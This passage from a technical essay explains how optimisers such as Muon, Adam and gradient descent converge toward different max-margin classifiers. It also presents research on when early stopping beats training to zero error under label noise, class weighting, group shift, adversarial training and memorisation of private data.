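where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and Σ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, the singular values. They measure how strongly G stretches inputs along each of these directions. Ideal Muon replaces every singular value of the gradient with 1 and moves the weights along −UVᵀ.

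Ideal Muon is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. It makes all the nonzero singular values of an update equal, just as sign descent changes every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. Gradient descent is steepest descent in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If a training input is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, gradient descent keeps that 2 to 1 ratio, while ideal Muon gives both entries equal weight. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Fan and colleagues that ideal Muon reaches the largest spectral-norm margin on linear classifiers with several classes.

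Actual Muon only approximates UVᵀ, because an exact decomposition is expensive for large matrices. It divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε, usually 10⁻⁷, and then applies the polynomial

p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

five times to the singular values, using only matrix multiplications. This brings most singular values roughly to 1. But if s is tiny, only the first term matters, and five applications multiply s by 3.4445⁵, or about 485. They do this to all tiny singular values equally, so the ratios between them stay the same.

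In October 2026, Wu and colleagues proved that Muon therefore ends at the Frobenius max-margin direction for linear classifiers trained on full batches with small fixed steps. The result holds for any fixed number of polynomial applications and any fixed positive ε. As with Adam, the gradient eventually becomes much smaller than ε. By the calculation above, with the usual settings it has to fall well below 10⁻⁷/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a run that ends before then stays in the first phase.

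Removing ε does not restore the spectral margin. For the diagonal example, five applications of the polynomial turn the ratio of 2 into about 0.62, so Muon permanently overshoots the spectral ratio of 1. Wu and colleagues could recover the spectral margin with a simpler cubic polynomial by applying it more times per step as training continues. Their schedule requires 69 applications at step one million. For the standard polynomial, their proof requires a constant that varies with the gradient and a random number.

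### Evidence from neural networks

The theorems about other norms are again weaker for networks than for linear classifiers. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the analysis of steepest descent to homogeneous networks. According to Li and colleagues, it shows that steepest descent converges to a KKT point of the margin problem in the method's own norm. Such a point need not have the widest margin. Wu and colleagues cite a similar 2026 result by Gronich and Vardi for ideal Muon. The results above on Adam's two phases, mini-batches and Muon's return to the Frobenius margin do not cover networks.

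*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* also reports training a two-layer ReLU network on 100 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 6. The network typically fitted the training set within ten steps. With ε = 10⁻⁸, Adam's steps became gradient-like after about 3,000 steps. At that point its Euclidean margin was closer to sign descent's than to gradient descent's, and this was still true after 100,000 steps in all eight runs. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the margin moved closer to gradient descent's and stayed there in only three of eight runs. For training runs of ordinary length, Adam's first phase may therefore matter more than its limit.

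### Which margin generalises better

Which margin is better depends on the data. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) compares gradient descent with ideal, full-batch Muon on linear classifiers with noisy labels. It uses a matrix version of the 100,000-dimensional example of benign overfitting. Each input is a matrix yS + Z, where y is the correct label, S is a signal common to all inputs, and Z is a random component that differs for each example. The classifier can use Z to memorise an example's label, but this doesn't help it classify new inputs.

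Z has the form λuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and λ is a number. In one version of the data, each example has its own random u but all share the same v. In the other, both vectors are random for each example. Braun and colleagues trained on 100 examples, each with a 45% chance of having its label flipped. The signal's only nonzero singular value was 1, λ was 125, and the vectors had 100,000 dimensions. When v was shared, Muon classified new inputs almost perfectly, while gradient descent was close to guessing. When v was random, gradient descent did much better than Muon.

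A rough calculation for these settings, using the formulas of Braun and colleagues for Muon, gives the following errors on new inputs:

| Classifier | Shared v | Random v |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, limit | 49% | almost 0 |
| Muon, first step | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| Muon, limit | 0.6% | 40% |

For gradient descent, the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its given label, is again close to the max-margin solution. The signal on a new input is about 10, because 55 correct labels outweigh 45 flipped ones. If v is shared, the overlap between the memorised components and a new input's component depends only on u, and the noise is about 490. If both vectors are random, the overlaps are far smaller and the noise is about 1.6.

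Muon limits the damage when v is shared. The memorised components then add up to a matrix with only one nonzero singular value, which Muon sets to 1, the same as for the signal. When v is random, their sum has 100 nonzero singular values, and Muon sets each of them to 1. This does little harm at the first step. But the signal works against the flipped labels, so the flipped examples have higher losses and gain influence, until they reduce the signal almost as strongly as the correctly labelled examples increase it. The signal then nearly stops growing, while the memorised part keeps growing at full speed. In the limit, the signal has only about 0.3% of the weight of each memorised direction.

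The same logic applies to the older comparison between Adam and gradient descent. Gunasekar and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Wilson and colleagues, which found that adaptive methods tended to generalise worse than stochastic gradient descent with momentum on neural networks, even after both had fitted the training data. A dataset whose true rule gives every feature similar weight could favour the max-norm solution instead.

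The spectral limit in the table is also that of ideal Muon. By the theorem of Wu and colleagues, the practical version with small fixed steps would eventually move away from that limit and towards the Frobenius solution. On the data with random v, its test error would then fall again, from about 40% to almost zero, long after the training error had reached zero.

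## When stopping early gives a better classifier

Longer training would eventually fix Muon's classifier on the data with random v. But on other noisy datasets, gradient descent passes close to a good classifier before it fits every label, then moves away from it. On these datasets, early stopping (ending training at a time chosen for performance on unseen data) gives a better classifier than training to zero error.

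### Labels that no classifier can fully predict

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied data for which logistic regression is exactly the right model. The inputs are Gaussian, and an input x has the label +1 with probability

1/(1 + exp(−w\*·x)),

where w\* is a fixed vector. If this probability is 80%, even the best classifier is wrong about such inputs a fifth of the time, so no hyperplane separates the data source. But the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. Some hyperplane therefore always separates the training set, and gradient descent eventually turns towards the max-margin solution.

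Besides the test error, Wu and colleagues considered the test loss, which is the expected logistic loss on a new example, and the calibration error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and the true probability. If "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value, the three are related by

excess test error ≤ 2√(calibration error) ≤ √(2 · excess test loss).

A nearly optimal test loss therefore guarantees good probabilities and good decisions, but a classifier can also make good decisions with poor probabilities.

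Suppose gradient descent starts at zero and stops as soon as its training loss is no higher than that of w\*. Wu and colleagues proved that the excess test loss then goes to zero as the number of examples grows. If w\* is infinitely long, which is possible in infinitely many dimensions, they replace it with a shortened version. The proof uses an inequality that holds for every vector v and every number of small enough steps t:

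||w(t) − v||²/(2ηt) + L(w(t)) ≤ L(v) + ||v||²/(2ηt).

Setting v = w\* in the inequality shows that, while the training loss of w(t) is at least that of w\*, w(t) is no further from w\* than zero is, so it is at most twice as long as w\*. At the stopping time, w(t) also fits the training data as well as w\* does. For short weight vectors and enough examples, the training loss is a good estimate of the test loss, so the test loss of w(t) must also be close to that of w\*.

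If training never stops, every predicted probability goes to 0 or 1. For an input whose true probability is 80%, the squared calibration error is then at least 0.04. The test loss grows without limit for the same reason as the validation loss, even if w points in a good direction.

### Why interpolation needs so many examples

Fitting all the training labels can worsen a classifier's decisions as well as its predicted probabilities. Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound on the test error of every classifier that fits them all.

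Rescale the inputs so that all d directions have variance 1, and suppose that the labels depend on only a few of these directions. Because the labels are noisy, any classifier that uses only the informative directions clearly mislabels some number m of the training examples, and m is at least a fixed share of n. An interpolating classifier has to correct these m examples using the other directions, which contain no information about the labels. No vector of length 1 in those directions can give all m examples a score above about √(2d/m). If s is the length of the informative part of w and r the length of the rest, interpolation therefore requires

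0.4s ≤ r√(2d/m).

So the angle between w and w\* must be at least of order √(m/d). The excess test error grows like the square of this angle, so it is at least of order n/d. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the margin, so the same lower bound applies to the max-margin solution.

When d is about n log n, the bound is of order 1/log n. Wu and colleagues state it as 1/√(log n), but their proof supports only 1/log n. An interpolating classifier then needs at least exp(c/ε) examples, for some constant c, to reach an excess error of ε, while early stopping needs only a power of 1/ε under mild conditions. With c = 1, interpolation would need about 500 million examples to reach an excess error of 5 percentage points, and about 10⁴³ to reach 1 point. This comparison assumes that the number of dimensions, d, grows with n. If d stayed fixed, a large enough noisy training set would no longer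 be linearly separable, so no linear classifier could interpolate it.

The bound is weak at ordinary sample sizes. With 1,000 examples in 7,000 dimensions and m = 100, it guarantees a tilt of only 2°. It also becomes negligible when d is far larger than n, so it doesn't rule out benign overfitting. The max-margin solution may do much worse than the bound, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that its excess error need not vanish when the variances of the inputs fall quickly.

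Their simulation uses 1,000 training examples in 2,000 dimensions. Direction i has variance 1/i², and w\* is 1 in the first 100 directions and 0 in the rest. Even w\* mislabels about 29% of new inputs. Gradient descent came close to the best possible test loss and test error when stopped at a suitable time, but both rose as training continued and it began to interpolate.

As in boosting, early stopping acts much like a weight penalty. Wu and colleagues compared w after t steps with the solution for a penalty of (λ/2)||w||², where λ = 1/(ηt). The angle between the two is never more than 45°, and w is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised solution. Their guarantees for early stopping therefore also apply to penalised training with little change.

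### Two overlapping clouds

*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, August 2026) gives sharper results for two Gaussian clouds with randomly flipped labels. It proves that early stopping achieves the best rate any method can guarantee if the variances of the inputs fall quickly and smoothly. When the i-th largest variance falls like 1/i², the excess test error after training on n examples is of order n^(−2/3). Every interpolating linear classifier has an excess error of at least order 1/log n when the input dimension d is about n log n. With a million examples and all constants set to 1, the excess error is 0.0001 for early stopping, and the lower bound for interpolating classifiers is 0.07.

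Buna and colleagues also ran gradient descent on 972 examples in 3,888 dimensions, with 10% of the labels flipped. The excess error fell, then rose as training approached interpolation.

Engineers cannot use either stopping rule directly, because both depend on the unknown best classifier. Wu and colleagues compare the training loss with that of w\*, while Buna and colleagues stop when w is four times as long as the ideal weight vector. The theorems prove that a good stopping time exists, but engineers have to look for it with validation data.

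These results are compatible with Shamir's theorem, which guarantees a low test error at every late stopping time when a single direction separates everything the data source can produce by a fair margin. In the models of Wu and Buna, the source is noisy, and the training set is separable only because the data have so many dimensions. Training error reaches zero in both cases, but the size of the margin can help tell them apart. A margin is evidence that longer training is safe only if it is clearly wider than random labels would allow, and the 100,000-dimensional example had no such margin.

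### Wrong labels on handwritten digits

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (November 2026), Baygorrea and Gomes measured how much late training harms a small neural network. They replaced a share of the MNIST training labels with random wrong ones, trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units for 200 epochs, and tested it on correct labels. The table gives averages over ten runs.

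| Wrong training labels | Best test accuracy (%) | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when the network had memorised 10% of wrong labels | Final test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 109 | – | 98.5 |
| 20% | 97.3 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 85.5 |
| 40% | 96.5 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 65.9 |
| 60% | 94.8 | 4.1 | 11.8 | 43.0 |
| 80% | 86.3 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 20.0 |

The extra epochs did almost no harm when the training labels were all correct. When some were wrong, test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before the network had memorised many of the wrong labels. It then fell to about the share of training labels that were correct, which is roughly what a nearest-neighbour classifier would score.

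Training error is a misleading guide to when to stop. With 40% of the labels wrong, the network at epoch 5 predicted the true label for 96% of the mislabelled training images. Those predictions counted as errors against the given labels, so its training error was still 41% although its test accuracy was near its peak. Across the noisy runs, training to the last epoch or until the training loss levelled off gave a test accuracy 12 to 66 percentage points lower than at the best epoch.

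None of these noisy runs reached 99.9% training accuracy. The harm occurred while the network was still fitting its training set, as in the earlier experiments of Arpit and colleagues. On such data, therefore, the best time to stop is long before training error reaches zero. The noise was artificial, and the study used only one architecture.

### Class weights that wear off

Engineers often multiply the loss on some training examples by a constant c, for instance to compensate for a rare class. On separable data, the effect of such weights fades during training. For the exponential loss, the reason is that

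c · exp(−u) = exp(−(u − log c)).

A weight of c has the same effect as lowering the example's score by log c. The scores grow without bound, but log c stays the same, so the weight matters less and less for the direction of w. The hard-margin problem, which determines the limiting direction, contains no weights.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with a negative example at −1 and a positive one at 1, and the positive example has a weight of 256 in the loss. Under gradient flow from zero, with an intercept, the weight first pushes the decision boundary towards the negative example, to −0.70 at t = 1. The boundary then moves back to −0.34 at t = 100 and −0.13 at t = 10⁸, and converges to 0, the same limit as without the weight.

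In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) looked for this effect in neural networks. They trained convolutional networks for 1,000 epochs to separate 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs in CIFAR-10, with weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of images that the networks labelled as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship between the weights and that share. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. The 82% figure is slightly inflated because each of those models was a majority vote of nine networks, which averages out some of the random variation.

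The effect of class weights can take much longer to fade than a normal training run lasts. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT, a transformer for text, for three or four epochs, but when Byrd and Lipton trained it to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. Class weights may therefore work in practice because engineers stop early. If so, the weights' effect depends on when training stops as well as on the chosen ratio.

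A weight penalty preserved part of the effect, as the theory predicts, because it keeps the scores finite. Dropout did not preserve the effect. In a ResNet, the effect lasted for 1,000 epochs with normalisation layers but not without them, and Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why. Removing examples of one class also had a lasting effect, which also fits the theory because removing a support vector changes the max-margin solution, while weighting or repeating it does not. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained these findings formally using implicit bias and margin theory.

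### Small groups

A classifier with high average accuracy can still fail on a small group of examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against a water background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network that relies on the background misclassifies these images, even though it classifies most of the others correctly.

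Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the group where it is currently highest. They also used two other datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare in the data. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The table gives the test accuracy (%) on the worst group.

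| Dataset | Ordinary, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, full training | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 6.7 | 76.9 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 25.0 | 41.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

After full training, the networks labelled at least 99% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group. Group DRO then has little left to correct, for much the same reason that class weights lose their effect as training continues. On CelebA, it made no difference. With early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, though average accuracy was one to three points lower than with ordinary training.

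With ordinary training, early stopping reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 6.7%, because the network had not yet learned the exceptions. The early-stopped network labelled only 7% of the worst group's training images correctly, although its average test accuracy was 93.8%. This fits Feldman's argument that classifiers may need to memorise rare cases. Late training harms a small group only in comparison with stopping early under a method that protects that group.

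### Robustness to small changes

Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by training it on altered images. At each step, a search procedure changes the pixels slightly to raise the loss as much as possible, and the network trains on the result. The robust test error is the share of test images that the network mislabels after they are altered in this way.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that error on adversarially perturbed test images rises substantially if training continues too long. In these runs, the attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, or 4/255 on ImageNet.

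| Dataset | Lowest robust test error (%) | Final robust test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest test error came shortly after the first cut in step size, at epoch 100 of 200, though the robust training loss kept falling. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point by test error, which makes early stopping look slightly better than it is, but that small bias cannot explain gaps of 7 to 23 points.

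Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in adversarial training. The newer method TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which plain adversarial training matched when stopped early. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Weight penalties and data augmentation did no better than early stopping, though extra unlabelled data helped at some epochs.

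Lyu and Li, and Papyan and colleagues, found that robustness grows late in training, but they trained their networks on unaltered images. Longer training can therefore make an ordinary network somewhat more robust, while making an adversarially trained one much less robust.

### Private details in language models

Longer training can also make a language model memorise more of its training text. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (*TRAP*, September 2026) fine-tuned models with 70 million to about a billion parameters on invented job applications, student essays containing personal details, and medical cases with patient identifiers. They measured memorisation by testing how well several scores could distinguish private details in the training data from similar details the model had not seen. Most of these scores depend on the probability the model gives to the detail.

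Memorisation kept rising until training had run for about ten times as many epochs as it took to reach the lowest validation loss, and then levelled off. Stopping at the lowest validation loss therefore prevented much of it. The scores measure whether a detail left a trace in the model, not whether an attacker could make the model print it.

Early stopping was least effective at preventing the memorisation of rare details. In one experiment, most of the 2,000 training examples involved copying contact details from an application, which the model could learn to do in general. In 1% of them, the answer was a random four-digit number that was not in the text, so the model could only memorise it. The model memorised these numbers far more strongly than when it trained on the same 20 examples alone. When it trained on them alone, there was nothing general to learn, and the validation loss was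 lowest after one epoch. In the mixture, the other examples kept lowering the validation loss for several more epochs, which gave the model more chances to memorise the numbers.

### What to monitor

The average loss or error on a validation set can hide each of these last three problems. Engineers who care about one of them need to measure it separately, as the error on a small group, the error under attack or the memorisation of private text, and take it into account when they choose a stopping time.

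The advice of Soudry and colleagues to follow the validation error holds if only the decisions matter, even when some validation labels are wrong. For two classes and a share p of randomly flipped labels, Buna and colleagues point out that

measured error = p + (1 − 2p) · error on the correct labels.

With p = 10%, true errors of 5% and 10% appear as 14% and 18%. The better classifier still has the lower measured error, but the smaller difference takes more validation examples to detect.

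If users rely on the predicted probabilities, validation loss is a better guide than validation error. When the loss reaches its minimum at an earlier epoch than the error, an engineer can rescale the later network's scores using one part of the validation data, then compare the two networks' losses on the rest. If the later network still has the higher loss, the earlier one is the better choice for probabilities.
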